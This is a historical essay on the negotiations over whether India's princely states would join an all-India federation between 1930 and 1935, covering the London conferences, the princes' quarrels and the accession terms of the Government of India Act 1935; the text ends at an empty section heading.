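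Sir Akbar Hydari, Hyderabad's finance minister, led its delegation. Keyes thought him too timid to support federation, but the other two plans gave Hydari a strong reason to reconsider, because both would create the responsible British Indian centre that Hyderabad feared. In September Hydari drew up a scheme that would abolish the British Indian centre. A federal assembly of only 72 members would replace it, with 36 from the provinces, 24 from the states and 12 nominated by the Crown. The states and the Crown's nominees together could therefore match the provinces' votes. This assembly would deal with common concerns, and the provinces would take over most other subjects. The Crown would keep defence, foreign affairs, finance, law and order, and relations with the states.

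On the voyage to London, Hydari explained the scheme to Sir George Schuster, the Finance Member of the Government of India. Schuster sympathised with his wish to keep popular politicians out, but told him the politicians would never agree to lose their "central political stage". Hydari then revised the scheme to allow a separate legislature for British India. He insisted that this legislature should have no influence over the federal assembly, and that the provinces should elect their federal members directly.

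### The German precedent

Other people in India besides the princes' advisers were looking for a federal model. In 1926 Sir Frederick Whyte, the first president of the Legislative Assembly in Delhi, published *India, A Federation?*, which compared seven federal constitutions. He thought that England's system depended more on the habits of its people than on its institutions, so India would have to look elsewhere for institutions. Two years later C. P. Ramaswami Aiyar, a lawyer who would attend the London conference, argued for an Indian federation in a speech at Mysore. The Aga Khan, a Muslim leader who headed the British Indian delegation in London, had recommended the German example in 1918.

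In *Federal India*, Haksar and Panikkar surveyed the main federal constitutions and found fault with nearly all of them. They thought that Canada's was too centralised, that Switzerland's suited only a small country, and that Australia's gave the lower house too much control over the federal executive. The American states and the members of the Soviet Union were all republics, and the American states also lacked centuries of loyalty to local dynasties. But the German Empire that Bismarck founded in 1871 had united kings and princes while leaving them on their thrones, and the book reprinted its constitution as an appendix.

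Three features of that constitution appealed to the princes. Member states gave up only specified powers and kept their own governments. They sat in a federal council, the Bundesrat, which could veto legislation affecting their sovereignty. They could also join on different terms, and Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg received special guarantees over such subjects as railways, posts and telegraphs. In 1933 the Chamber of Princes commissioned a legal opinion from two jurists in Berlin, Viktor Bruns and Carl Bilfinger. They argued that states could be equal in law but differ in representation and privileges, and gave the example of Bavaria, which had kept its own tax on beer. This doctrine suited the Chamber well because its members had quarrelled over rank since its first session.

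The analogy had weaknesses. Prussia, which dominated the German Empire, was itself a monarchy, whereas provinces with elected governments would dominate an Indian federation. Haksar and Panikkar considered federalism and parliamentary government "essentially incompatible" because they expected an elected lower house to overpower an upper house that represented the states. But their own plan accepted responsible government for British India, and the politicians they would need as allies wanted it at the federal centre too. Haksar and Panikkar also believed that the German constitution had failed because the central government kept gaining power at the states' expense. As a remedy, they proposed a stronger supreme court and a single national army to replace the states' separate forces, which would have been a considerable sacrifice for the princes.

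### The offer in London

The states sent ten rulers and six ministers or advisers to London, including the whole Standing Committee. Irwin chose several of the others to represent the large southern states, the smaller states and the more conservative rulers. According to *A Princely Archive* (Legg, 2017), a description of Bikaner's private papers, Bikaner arrived exhausted from the League of Nations and the Imperial Conference but still worked to get the princes to take a common line. On 2 November they agreed that the states should join British India in a federal structure to control matters of common concern.

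This agreement gave the princes a great advantage over the British Indian delegates, who were divided between Hindus and Muslims and included no one from Congress. Sir Tej Bahadur Sapru, who led the Indian Liberals, wrote to his son on 14 November that "the only organized party here is that of the Princes". Copland (1997), in *A vision splendid*, describes this as perhaps the only time that the princes were at the forefront of Indian politics and had a chance to shape their own future.

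The King opened the conference on 12 November, and the debate began five days later. The delegates had to consider whether India's constitution should be federal or unitary (with a single sovereign parliament). According to the official proceedings, the Government of India's *Indian Round Table Conference* (1931), Sapru spoke first and asked the princes whether they were prepared to join an all-India federation. He said he wanted them because they would steady the constitution, start the unification of India at once, and bring practical experience of defence. He added that he had no doubt Bikaner would address the subject.

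Bikaner then announced that the states were willing to contribute to India's future through a federation. Sapru had helped him write this reply, so the sequence of speeches, which Legg calls remarkable in *Round Table Conference Geographies*, was less spontaneous than it looked.

Bikaner's offer was also highly conditional. He said that the princes would enter only of their own free will, and that their final answer would depend on the federation's structure and safeguards. Their treaties were with the Crown, which could not transfer them without the princes' consent. They would reform their own states "in our own time and in our own way". He asked for a supreme court to decide disputes about treaty rights, and for an agreed list of the subjects that concerned both the states and British India. Some princes, he said, also wanted a council to advise the Viceroy on the states. He did not expect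 the federation to be complete for some time.

Few delegates dwelt on these conditions in the debate. The Indian Liberal Srinivasa Sastri said that he had "struggled hard" against federation until a few days earlier but was now a convert. He warned that federation and Dominion Status might later weaken each other if their supporters pushed too far. B. V. Jadhav, from Bombay, thought the princes might do better to form their own federation first and join British India after some years of experience, but he would not stand in their way. The Government of India's own reform proposals treated federation as a distant ideal, and on 22 November The Spectator declared them already out of date.

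Haksar defended the princes' change of mind on 21 November. He blamed the reforms of 1919, which had given British India a legislature whose decisions affected the states without giving them a say. His example was the fixing of the rupee at one shilling and sixpence, which affected the whole country but which the states had nowhere to object to. The grievance was real, and the unanimous vote on customs revenue in 1926 suggests that many princes shared it. Haksar was less convincing when he said that the princes sought no exclusive advantage and had come to England's rescue, as in 1857. Within a fortnight, Bikaner was telling the Prime Minister that the princes could not federate until they knew where they stood on paramountcy.

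### What the allies wanted

Sapru needed the princes because he had failed to unite the British Indian delegation. He had arrived intending to demand a declaration in favour of Dominion Status, but the Muslim delegates would not support one without guarantees for their community. He therefore turned to federation to obtain responsible government at the centre. At the end of November he wrote to a colleague that "if we leave the States out, we shall get nothing".

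Sapru considered responsibility at the centre essential. The Simon Commission had offered more self-government only in the provinces, and he told the conference that elected provincial ministers could not work beneath a central government that answered to no Indian legislature. He predicted such a system would break down within a week. He was willing to leave the army under the Viceroy and accept other safeguards for a time, as long as they did not destroy the principle of responsibility.

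Conservative and Liberal politicians in Britain had feared that the Indian delegates would present a united demand for Dominion Status. The princes' offer gave them something else to discuss. Sir Malcolm Hailey, a constitutional adviser the government had brought to London, wrote to Irwin on 14 November that the proposal might be only "a good red herring", but with luck might turn out to be a salmon worth catching. He thought British politicians would concede more responsible government if the princes had a large share of the federal assembly and the Viceroy could nominate many of its other members. Lord Reading, the former Viceroy who now spoke for the Liberals on India, remarked that Simon's commission would have written a very different report if it had known what the princes would do.

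Sir Samuel Hoare, a Conservative delegate, stated his party's interest most plainly in a memorandum of 12 December 1930, writing that a federal constitution would let Britain "yield a semblance of responsible government" while keeping real control. He was more tactful in public, but still discouraging. British Official Wireless' *Conservative View* reported that in January he told a committee of the conference that none of the conditions associated with responsible government in Britain appeared to exist in India.

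Sapru and Hoare could therefore both welcome the princes, Sapru because he hoped their presence would reassure the British enough to hand over power, and Hoare because he hoped it would make the transfer largely nominal. The Standing Committee wanted relief from the Political Department. None of these aims required the weak federal assembly that Hydari had in mind.

### A stronger federation than Hydari had planned

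The conference asked its Federal Structure Committee to design the federation. Bikaner, Bhopal, Hydari, Ismail and Haksar represented the states on the committee, and Sapru, Reading and Hoare were also members. The committee's interim report of 12 December, printed in the papers laid before Parliament (*Indian Round Table Conference*, HMSO, 1931), already departed from Hydari's scheme in several ways.

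He had wanted to keep the federal assembly apart from British Indian politics. The committee recommended a single legislature of two chambers, both with members from the states and from British India. It would handle federal business and any British Indian subjects that the provinces could not yet take over. The committee admitted that the states' representatives would then sit in a body that dealt with some matters that did not concern them, but it preferred this anomaly to the complications of a separate British Indian legislature and executive.

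The federation would also handle just over thirty subjects under the provisional list, including railways, shipping, posts, customs, salt, currency, banking, opium and emigration. As concessions, the committee allowed the states to choose their representatives in their own way and to negotiate over which federal subjects they would go on administering themselves. It also promised to take account of the treaties of states with ports. But the states would have to follow a common policy, and federal laws would have full force throughout the federation. The committee wanted a procedure for adding subjects to the list, and wrote that a new state "must contain within itself the capacity for growth". Haksar and Panikkar had blamed this kind of growth for the failure of the German constitution.

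By January the committee had gone further, largely because Sapru and the other Hindu Liberals pressed for a strong centre. It recommended that the federation eventually inherit several of the Government of India's powers, including those over income tax, public order, and the civil and criminal law. The Muslim delegates objected because they expected Hindus to dominate the centre and wanted the provinces to have these powers. Hydari had similar misgivings, since he had come to London to protect Hyderabad from a powerful central government and was now helping to design one that included it. The Nizam responded later that year by making his entry conditional on a written British guarantee of protection.

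The Standing Committee was much less troubled, because its members were still thinking mainly about paramountcy. Hailey had told Irwin in November that they seemed to want "the extinction of the Political Department, rather than the creation of a Federal constitution". Its members raised paramountcy with the Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, on 3 December and again on 9 January. At the second meeting Bikaner, supported by Alwar and Patiala, complained of a "stone-wall of departmental prejudice" in India and asked for an eminent British lawyer to be added to the Political Department. The Maharaja of Rewa privately dissociated himself from their views in December, because he believed the states would still need unrestricted paramountcy to protect them from agitation in British India.

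In January Charles Watson, the Political Secretary in Delhi, suggested countering the pressure on the government by abandoning non-interference and forcing the princes to improve conditions for their subjects, so that they would welcome an effective federation as an escape. Irwin also saw that the government's position was weak, because the princes would have no reason to federate if Britain both promised never to transfer the states to an Indian government and made large concessions on paramountcy.

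The conference closed on 19 January 1931 with a unanimous resolution that accepted the committees' reports as material for a future constitution. The resolution did not commit any of the princes to joining. Irwin had still not held the talks on paramountcy that he had promised the Standing Committee at Simla. But his term was due to end in April, and the princes themselves asked to postpone the talks.

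## How did the princes fall out over federation between 1931 and 1935?

The Standing Committee had asked to postpone the paramountcy talks mainly because its members had begun to quarrel. Bikaner and Patiala had worked together for ten years without liking each other, and Patiala resented Bikaner's reputation as the abler statesman. When Patiala sought another year as Chancellor in March 1931, Bikaner backed the Nawab of Bhopal, who narrowly won.

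### Patiala's revolt and the confederation plan

On 15 June Patiala gave the press a pamphlet attacking the federal scheme that the princes had offered in London while he was Chancellor. He called it a "radical innovation" that would undermine the states' institutions. He proposed instead to enlarge the Chamber into a "Union of States". Its standing committee would confer with one from the British Indian legislature on common concerns.

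The Spectator thought that this might flatter the smaller states but was too impractical for anyone else to take seriously. A week later, after Bikaner answered Patiala in public, the magazine reckoned that eight principal states, with half the population of all the states, were committed to the principle of federation. In July a meeting of princes in Bombay rejected Patiala's scheme, and The Spectator reported that he had made "a qualified withdrawal", but in August he and his cousin, the Maharaja of Dholpur, published a plan for a confederation.

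Under the London scheme, each state would join the federation separately, and the more important ones would send their own representatives to its legislature. Under the confederation plan, the states would first unite among themselves, and an enlarged Chamber would then serve as an electoral college to choose representatives for all of them. Federal ministers would answer to the legislature only on matters that strictly concerned both the states and British India.

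The idea came from Sir Prabhashankar Pattani, regent of Bhavnagar in Kathiawar. In September 1930 he had argued that the states, "standing together as a collective body", could make British India take account of their united strength, while a state that joined alone would be "swallowed up".

The smaller states liked the plan, and the Chief of Sangli and the Raja of Sarila spoke for it. There were too many of them for each to have a seat in a federal legislature, but in an electoral college they could at least influence who sat there. Patiala hoped they would be grateful enough to make him Chancellor again. Dholpur was more worried about his own state, which bordered the British district of Agra, and dreaded the democratic propaganda coming across the boundary.

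Small states soon demanded individual places in the enlarged Chamber. Bikaner, who had warned in 1921 against letting lesser rulers outvote the rest, spent much of the summer threatening them. In a circular of July 1931 he wrote that the larger states would have to protect themselves by taking "a plurality of votes", both in the Chamber and in the federal legislature.

The largest states also opposed the plan. Mysore, Baroda and Travancore would not let an electoral college choose their representatives. Udaipur, Jodhpur and Jaipur had always stayed aloof from the Chamber. The Maharaja of Rewa resented the way a few Chamber princes claimed to speak for everyone, and the college would have given them more power over him. He opposed the plan even though he might have been expected to sympathise with it, since his state lay less than a hundred miles from Allahabad, a centre of Congress politics,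 and in 1930 some of his nobles had tried to bring in Jawaharlal Nehru to settle a dispute. The Nizam of Hyderabad wanted a federal centre with few powers, as the plan proposed, but he would not take instructions from the Chamber.

Pattani's argument for unity was sound but limited. The rulers whose support mattered most had less to gain than the others, because in a confederation the representatives of Hyderabad or Mysore would owe their seats to a body of much smaller states.

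### The Nawanagar customs dispute

In August 1931 Sir Samuel Hoare became Secretary of State for India in Britain's new coalition, the National Government. When he met the princes at the second London conference that autumn, he was dismayed to find "scarcely a friend amongst them". They talked as if Britain would leave India within five years. Irwin had made a truce with Gandhi earlier in the year, and Lord Willingdon, who succeeded him as Viceroy, had spent his first five months assuring the princes that a "Gandhi Raj" was not imminent. Bhopal complained to Willingdon that agitation had won new powers for British India, while the princes could not even get Britain to confirm their treaty rights.

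Hoare thought he could reassure the princes by sending just one dispute to arbitration. He almost certainly meant the Government of India's dispute with Ranjitsinhji, the ruler of Nawanagar.

Princely states held the entire coast of Kathiawar, some 600 miles long. The Indian States Enquiry Committee (1932), which examined the states' financial claims, traced the dispute to 1905, when the Government of India set up customs posts along the peninsula's land frontier. These posts, known as the Viramgam Line, taxed goods entering British India from the states' ports. The government withdrew the line in 1917. The states promised to charge duties at least as high as those at British Indian ports, and in return they could keep the money, even on goods that went on to British India. The government reserved the right to reconsider if its revenue interests became "very important", for instance because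 a state had built a port for large vessels.

Before accepting, Ranjitsinhji asked whether this condition would hinder the healthy development of his state's resources. Officials replied in a letter that they did not intend it to, and he based his later case on that letter.

He then developed the port of Bedi. Large ships anchored in the Gulf of Cutch, and lighters took their cargo up an eight-mile creek to a new basin with warehouses and a railway. By 1923 merchants were shipping matches, sugar and silk from Bombay to Kathiawar and sending them back overland to British India, where they sold for less than goods imported through Bombay itself. Nawanagar's customs receipts rose from 10.49 lakhs of rupees in 1922–23 to 78.90 lakhs in 1926–27.

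In June 1927 officials met the coastal states at Mount Abu to look for an alternative to restoring the line. They first offered each state a guaranteed yearly payment if British Indian officers could run customs at its ports. The states refused to discuss this because they considered it an encroachment on their sovereignty. The officials then proposed a cap on the customs revenue each state could keep: 34 lakhs for Nawanagar, 20 for Baroda, 12 for Junagadh and 10 or less for the others. The other states all wanted Nawanagar's figure, arguing that their ports might grow as Bedi had. Ranjitsinhji wanted more than 34 lakhs because the calculation left out his best year.

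The states could not agree among themselves, and the customs line returned on 4 July. Bhavnagar had less at stake than its neighbours because agreements from the 1860s protected its main port. Its goods crossed the frontier duty-free, and it kept all its duty. The states were also potential competitors, and one told the Enquiry Committee that it would cut its tariff to attract trade once the 1917 agreement no longer bound it.

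In 1929 the Government of India decided that a state could keep no more than two lakhs a year in duty on goods passing into British India. The Enquiry Committee's figures show how much this cost Nawanagar.

| Year | Import duties collected by Nawanagar (lakhs of rupees) | Amount paid over on goods entering British India (lakhs of rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927–28 | 58.1 | 34.42 |
| 1928–29 | 79.3 | 62.22 |
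| 1929–30 | 98.1 | 75.15 |
| 1930–31 | 155.8 | 111.81 |

Almost all of the last payment came from sugar. The government had a reasonable case, since the 1917 condition was written to cover exactly the kind of growth Bedi had seen. But the government was also judging a dispute in which it stood to gain over a hundred lakhs a year. Ranjitsinhji became the keenest of the princes in supporting independent arbitration.

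At the end of 1931 the Government of India followed Hoare's advice and appointed a court of arbitration under Lord Dunedin, a senior British judge. This did not appease Ranjitsinhji, and in February 1932 he declared federation dangerous to the states and called for a return to the Simon Commission's Council of Greater India. About fifty Kathiawar rulers, meeting at Rajkot, supported him. The small states had their own reasons to follow him. Rushbrook Williams, now his legal adviser, told Hoare that many of them had only just realised that Bikaner and Bhopal were committing them without consulting them. They feared that federation would be "octopus like in its effect on them".

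Dunedin gave his award in 1934, a year after Ranjitsinhji's death. The Manawatu Standard's *Dispute over Duties* (1934) reported it as a posthumous victory, because Dunedin found that the government's demand for the duties was inconsistent with its undertaking. The financial result was modest. The Foreign and Political Department's file *Lord Dunedin's Award on the Nawanagar Port Case* (1934) records a decision to let Nawanagar keep up to five lakhs a year on goods leaving Kathiawar, whereas in 1930–31 it had handed over more than twenty times that amount.

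### The conditional acceptance of April 1932

The Rajkot meeting forced Bikaner and Bhopal to reach an agreement with their opponents. In March 1932 the princes agreed that a committee of their ministers should try to reconcile the federal and confederal schemes. Bikaner and Patiala also agreed that neither they nor their allies, Bhopal and Dholpur, would stand for Chancellor that year. This kept the peace between them but left the office to Ranjitsinhji, who was by then the Chamber's most determined opponent of federation.

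Hoare was alarmed that no prince had committed himself any further since the first London conference. The election of October 1931 had given the National Government an enormous Conservative majority, which would accept Indian ministers at the centre only in a federation with a strong princely element. Hoare wrote to Lord Lothian, who was in India to study the franchise, that if the Chamber was in a negative mood, its members must be persuaded "almost at any price" to adjourn. Otherwise, he predicted, nine out of ten members of Parliament would return to Simon's report.

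J. C. C. Davidson, the Conservative politician who chaired the Enquiry Committee, took up the task with his colleague Lord Hastings. On the evening of 30 March Davidson wrote to Ranjitsinhji and Bikaner, timing the letters to arrive the next afternoon, while the Standing Committee was discussing its resolution on federation. He warned Bikaner that nothing could be more disastrous than for their friends in England to think the princes were slow to act or would never agree among themselves. Hastings privately called the intervention "really rather dreadful", and Davidson never told Willingdon about it.

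On 1 April the Chamber resolved that the states would join an all-India federation, in the words quoted by Time, "on the assumption that the Crown will accept the responsibility" for the necessary safeguards. The princes wanted these safeguards written into the constitution. Their treaty rights were to remain "inviolate and inviolable", their sovereignty and internal independence were to stay intact, and the Crown was to keep all its existing obligations to them.

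Willingdon took this as a sign that the princes now thought federation inevitable. In November 1931 he had himself called it dangerous to make reform at the centre depend on federation, because that left India's fate "at the discretion of the states". But by March he had accepted that Parliament would allow nothing else.

Hoare's advisers were less hopeful, because they had compared the resolution with a proposal that Bhopal had made to Willingdon a few weeks earlier. Under Bhopal's formula, if a state claimed that a policy infringed its treaty rights and negotiation failed, the Viceroy would appoint an impartial tribunal whose decision would be final. The advisers concluded that the princes wanted the Crown to protect them even against the federal government, in the subjects they had handed over to it. Ranjitsinhji did want this. Bikaner and Bhopal cared more about restraining the Political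 Department, but they had to back the wider demand to reconcile with the others. Hoare decided that the Crown could not give this protection in federal matters. A Federal Court would hear those disputes, with a right of appeal to the Privy Council in London.

### Simla, September 1932

Ranjitsinhji tried to stop the discussions until Britain had met his views on paramountcy. In August 1932 he wrote to Hoare that the Standing Committee would no longer negotiate without a settlement. The cabinet's committee on India considered this close to blackmail. But Ranjitsinhji had not consulted Bikaner, Bhopal or Patiala, who announced that they would still discuss federation but would not join it without a satisfactory settlement.

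He stayed away when Willingdon met representatives of twenty-five states at Simla from 20 to 22 September. The representatives unanimously accepted the Federal Court's authority over federal disputes. They then spent much longer on disputes outside the federal field, where the Crown would still exercise paramountcy. Bikaner and Bhopal argued for a tribunal that could bind the Crown when a ruler accused it of breaking a treaty.

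Other states were the first to resist. Rewa, and Sir Akbar Hydari for Hyderabad, said it would be suicidal for the princes to weaken their protector while people in British India were openly challenging autocratic government. Willingdon added that Britain was unlikely to subordinate the Crown to an outside authority. Bikaner and Bhopal had to give way. The revised formula required the government to send a tribunal any dispute suitable for a court, but the tribunal could only advise. This was slightly better than the 1920 procedure, which the government had been free to ignore and had never used.

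Bikaner and Bhopal mainly feared the Political Department, while Rewa and the Nizam were more afraid of politicians in British India. Both fears were reasonable, and no common formula could have fully addressed both.

The Standing Committee had always assumed that the Nizam, who had fought Reading over Berar, would be the first to want limits on paramountcy, so Hydari's speech was an unwelcome surprise. But it did not make Hyderabad easier for the British to deal with. The Nizam still wanted a written guarantee of military protection, and he now asked for Berar to become a separate unit of the federation. Willingdon noticed that many princes resented the Standing Committee as a "very close corporation" run by Bikaner, Bhopal and Patiala. After Simla the three could no longer claim to speak for the states as a whole.

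### The quarrel over seats

The third London conference opened on 17 November 1932. Patiala's extravagance had brought his state close to financial collapse, and he could not attend. To spare his reputation, he asked Bikaner and Bhopal to stay at home too, and they agreed. Ministers therefore represented most of the states, and Hoare thought they had clear instructions not to commit their rulers too far.

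The ministers could not agree on the size of the federal upper house. The larger states wanted fewer than 200 members, with seats distributed by population and importance. The medium-sized states wanted more than 250, so that each of the 108 princes with a seat of his own in the Chamber could have one in the federation. Hydari mainly wanted to limit the number of British Indian politicians. Until the states settled the size, they could not divide the seats among themselves or with British India. They did compromise on how many states had to join before the federation could start.

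According to the official record, *Indian Round Table Conference* (1933), the British government suggested private consultations on the size of the two houses, but these changed nobody's mind. On 23 December 1932 the Raja of Sarila, speaking for small states with about 12 per cent of the states' population, admitted that there was "no hope of any agreement being reached among them" and asked Britain to make an award. The princes, who had come to London in 1930 as the best-organised party at the conference, now needed the British government to allot their seats.

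The same conference exposed doubts about what the princes had offered in 1930. Their representatives told a committee on legislative powers that they had never meant to give the federation full control of every subject on the provisional list. Federal law on railways, for example, might have to be limited to safety, maximum and minimum rates, and the exchange of traffic between lines. The federation would need to negotiate anything else with each state.

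Hydari and Nawab Liaqat Hyat Khan, Patiala's minister, insisted in the closing days that the states had not cooled towards federation. Liaqat said that the princes as a whole were as ready to enter as when they first pledged to do so. His own ruler's conduct over the previous eighteen months makes this hard to believe, though he was under some pressure to say it. Hydari was more candid when he reminded the British Indian delegates that the states' ministers also had constituencies, and that these were "Conservative constituencies".

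### The withdrawals of 1933

In March 1933 the British government published its proposals in a White Paper. Each ruler would sign an Instrument of Accession, naming the areas of government he gave up and any limits on them. A week earlier Willingdon had tried to explain the plan to about fifty princes and ministers in Delhi, but found them so divided by personal jealousies that he regretted the attempt.

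The Chamber's session at the end of the month went no better. *India's Princes*, a press report from Calcutta, described a resolution that again made entry into the federation conditional on safeguards, and a "striking speech" in which Bikaner urged his colleagues not to reject federation. But the rulers of Bhopal, Kashmir, Kolhapur and Travancore gave notice that they would leave the Chamber. Ranjitsinhji died in April. Patiala returned as Chancellor, with a Standing Committee on which Bikaner was the only other prince of much importance. Willingdon considered the Chamber, as a representative body, "moribund for the time being at any rate".

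Hoare kept pressing Willingdon for an assurance that the princes would federate. Willingdon replied that none would give one until the bill became an Act and they could see exactly where they stood. He thought this reasonable. He did brief political officers that March on the dangers of staying out, as the Viceroy's council would pay more and more attention to the British Indian legislature, in which the states had no voice.

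One officer, Colonel Wilberforce-Bell, went further and told the Deccan princes that people would call them reactionary if their refusal wrecked the scheme. Two visiting Conservative members of Parliament heard of his remarks. The government reprimanded him, but its opponents in Britain now had evidence that officials were putting undue pressure on the princes.

### Patiala, Churchill and the Bombay meeting

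These opponents were the "diehards", Conservatives led by Winston Churchill who rejected self-government at the centre of India. They needed proof that the princes did not want federation, and Patiala was willing to help. On 7 April 1934, he and the rulers of Dholpur, Panna, Jhalawar and Bahawalpur wrote to the Conservative member of Parliament John Courtauld to explain the Chamber's attitude. Churchill kept a copy of the letter among his papers.

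Willingdon suspected that Patiala expected honours in return for opposing the reforms. Vanity may have played a part, but Patiala also had political reasons to be afraid. In 1930 the All-India States' People's Conference, which campaigned for the princes' subjects, published an indictment of his spending and personal conduct. After that he could not leave his state without special arrangements to avoid hostile crowds.

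The Conference was also pressing Congress to take up its cause. In London in 1931 Gandhi had asked the princes to allow elected representatives and guarantee their subjects' rights, but he had not insisted when they refused. Leaders of the states' subjects complained to him in June 1934. Later that year Congress president Rajendra Prasad attacked the White Paper for letting princes nominate their representatives while continuing to rule as autocrats. Patiala answered in the Chamber in January 1935 with a tirade against democracy, which he called a "discredited political theory".

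By then the government's bill was before Parliament. In February princes and ministers met in Bombay to consider it and a draft Instrument of Accession. On 25 February they resolved that both were unacceptable "in their present form" and departed from agreements already made with the British government. Patiala got the news to Churchill through a contact at the *Morning Post*, a diehard newspaper, before official confirmation reached the India Office.

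Churchill used the resolution in the House of Commons the next day, 26 February 1935. According to Hansard, he called the princes' accession the "linch pin" of the whole policy and said it had now been pulled out. He pointed out that Hyderabad, Mysore and Travancore had supported the resolution, along with the princes who first proposed federation. "It is clear that the federal scheme is dead," he told the House. The Labour spokesman favoured some form of federation but agreed that the situation had changed and that the debate should wait.

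Hoare read out the whole resolution and replied that the princes had not rejected federation. Their main objection, as he understood it, was that a ruler had to accept the entire Act and then list the subjects on which it would apply to his state. They feared that a court might later find an unexpected power over them in another clause, so they wanted to accept only the provisions they named. Hoare said this could produce scores of different constitutions, and that Parliament would not know what sort of federation it was creating. He offered to amend any clause that threatened their sovereignty.

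On the treaties, he said he had left paramountcy out of the bill to protect the princes, because the Federal Court could interpret it if it went into the Act or the Instruments of Accession. He promised to confirm the treaties in a solemn form elsewhere.

Hoare read the resolution more accurately than Churchill did, since the princes had asked for changes and had not refused to join. He was less convincing when he called the differences matters of detail, because the princes were objecting to the method of accession itself. Churchill was right that the dissatisfaction reached well beyond Patiala. In the resolution, the princes endorsed criticisms from a committee of ministers under Hydari, who had defended federation in London two years earlier. But Churchill was wrong to attribute the princes' original offer to a bargain with representatives of Congress and other advanced parties, because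 Congress had boycotted the conference at which the princes made it.

Hansard for 5 March shows Churchill pressing Hoare again, this time about speeches reported from Bombay. Five days later Patiala, Bikaner and Bhopal called on Willingdon together. The Ashburton Guardian's *Reforms in India* (1935) reports that they gave him a long memorandum asking for the changes that the Bombay meeting had demanded. The election four years earlier had divided the three princes, but they now shared objections to the bill. That month Hoare published a further White Paper to satisfy Parliament that the princes had not vetoed federation. It set out their objections and the changes he was willing to make.

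## What did the Government of India Act 1935 offer the princely states?

Hoare's bill became law on 2 August 1935. It let each prince decide whether to join the federation by signing an Instrument of Accession. The eleven provinces of British India had no such choice and would enter automatically on the day the King proclaimed the federation. Elected governments took office in the provinces in 1937, under a separate part of the Act that did not depend on the princes joining. But the old central government, in which no minister answered to an elected legislature, would stay in place until enough princes had joined.

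### How a ruler would join

Under section 6 of the Act, reprinted in vLex's *Government of India Act 1935* (1935), a ruler who signed the Instrument of Accession bound himself, his heirs and his successors. He acceded to the federation so that the King, the Governor-General, the federal legislature and the Federal Court could carry out their federal functions in his state. He also promised to ensure that the parts of the Act that applied to his state took effect there.

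The princes had complained at Bombay in February 1935 that a ruler would have to accept the whole Act before he could list his exceptions. The final wording largely met this complaint by allowing federal authorities to act in a ruler's state only "by virtue of his Instrument of Accession" and subject to its terms.

The ruler then went through the list of federal subjects and, as Ashton explains, could refuse each one, accept it outright, or accept it with a limitation. A limitation could restrict the laws the federal legislature made for his state or what federal officials did there. The government published a draft Instrument in March 1935 and later revised it to fit the Act, according to *Federal India*, a September 1936 newspaper report on Papers Past.

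In theory a ruler could accept very little, but his Instrument had no effect until the King accepted it. The King could refuse any Instrument, and had to refuse one whose terms were inconsistent with "the scheme of Federation". A joint committee of both Houses of Parliament, chaired by Lord Linlithgow before he became Viceroy, had advised the government on how to use this power. Singh quotes its advice at length in *The Indian States under the Government of India Act, 1935*. The committee wanted every Instrument to take the same form and the lists of subjects to differ as little as possible. A ruler who wanted an exception should have to justify it, and the Crown should feel free to reject an accession that was "illusory or merely colourable".

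Hoare told the House of Commons that he would not let princes join under a "limited liability system". He expected them to accept the first forty-five items on the federal list, with some variation for treaty rights and local circumstances. These items included railways, aviation, banking, insurance, opium, firearms and the regulation of mines. He also promised to show Parliament the Instruments before asking it to approve the federation.

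Parliament had already written some concessions to the states into the list itself. The railway item stayed close to the narrow limits the states' ministers had asked for in 1932. The items on banking, insurance and trading companies excluded businesses that a federated state owned and ran only within its own borders.

### Whether a ruler could leave

Section 6 contained no procedure for leaving the federation. A ruler could sign a supplementary Instrument later, but only to give the federation more power. Answering a member of Parliament on 27 February 1935, Hoare said that a ruler could not withdraw a subject he had accepted or attach new limitations to it.

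A ruler's only way out before the federation began was to name a date in his Instrument, after which his accession would lapse if the federation had not started. This protected him from waiting indefinitely for other princes to decide.

A ruler who acceded also had some protection against later changes to the Act. Parliament could amend certain provisions, listed in the Second Schedule, without affecting his accession. But no such amendment could increase federal power over his state unless he accepted it in a supplementary Instrument. Section 6 did not cover what would happen to his accession if Parliament amended any other part of the Act.

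These guarantees protected a ruler against formal changes, but less against judges who interpreted an accepted subject broadly. Singh, a judge in Dholpur who dedicated his book to its ruler, gave examples from other federations. The United States federal government had used its power over the post office to pay for highways. Australia's federal government had tried to use excise duties to make manufacturers of farm machinery pay fair wages, although only the states could regulate wages. Singh thought that the Indian list's item on developing industries might similarly be read to cover prices and working conditions, and that another item might let federal committees demand a state's confidential documents.

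J. H. Morgan, a constitutional lawyer who advised the Chamber of Princes, was certain that the federation could not make laws for a state on a subject its ruler had refused to give up. He cited an Australian case in which the Privy Council had made the federal government prove it had the powers it claimed. His advice was reassuring about the subjects a ruler kept, but it did not settle how far federal power might expand through the subjects he gave up.

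Morgan and the government disagreed about what a ruler could put in his Instrument. The government held that he could limit federal laws and federal administration in his state, but not otherwise alter the Act's provisions. Morgan replied that the King was obliged to reject only terms that conflicted with the federation's general plan, so a ruler could opt out of a particular provision. Morgan's reading was plausible, but it would have helped a prince only if the government agreed with it, because the King could refuse an Instrument for any reason. If the King accepted unusual terms, no court could question their validity once the federation existed.

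The princes had wanted the Instrument of Accession to be a treaty, binding the Crown as well as themselves. Singh concluded that it was less than a treaty. Britain would not register it with the League of Nations or let the international court at The Hague interpret it.

### The reserved powers

The Governor-General would head the federal government and appoint ministers to advise him. On some matters he would not have to consult them, and on others he would have to hear their advice but could reject it. According to the table of contents in the official edition, Government of India (1935), one section dealt with defence, foreign affairs, church affairs and the tribal areas, which he would control himself. Other sections gave him power to issue ordinances, to enact laws on his own authority, and to take over if the constitution broke down. The Secretary of State in London would supervise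 him.

The Governor-General also had "special responsibilities", which allowed him to overrule his ministers for purposes that included protecting minorities, preventing discrimination against British goods, and protecting the rights of the princely states. For the princes, this last responsibility was one of the most important parts of the Act. If a ruler had accepted federal authority over a subject with limits, and the federal government ignored those limits, he could go to the Federal Court. But if federal action damaged a treaty right on a subject he had never handed over, he had to rely on the Governor-General to step in.

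The Governor-General's instructions told him to act against any measure that would endanger the economic life of a state. Singh observed that a measure could seriously harm a state without endangering its economic life. Some of the rulers' privileges also applied outside their own territory. For example, rulers with a salute of at least 19 guns could import goods for personal use duty-free, and rulers did not pay income tax on their property in British India. Both depended on British Indian laws, which the new federal legislature could change.

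The states' representatives wanted to list such privileges in a schedule to each Instrument, so that the Federal Court could enforce them. But Morgan, the princes' own lawyer, thought it "inconceivable" that the court would let an agreement between a prince and the Crown restrict what the federal legislature did in British India. Others pointed out that, under section 6, the Act applied to a state "subject to the provisions of the Instrument". But those words concerned how the Act applied to that state, so they were weak support for a limit on laws made for British India.

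### The Crown Representative and the Federal Court

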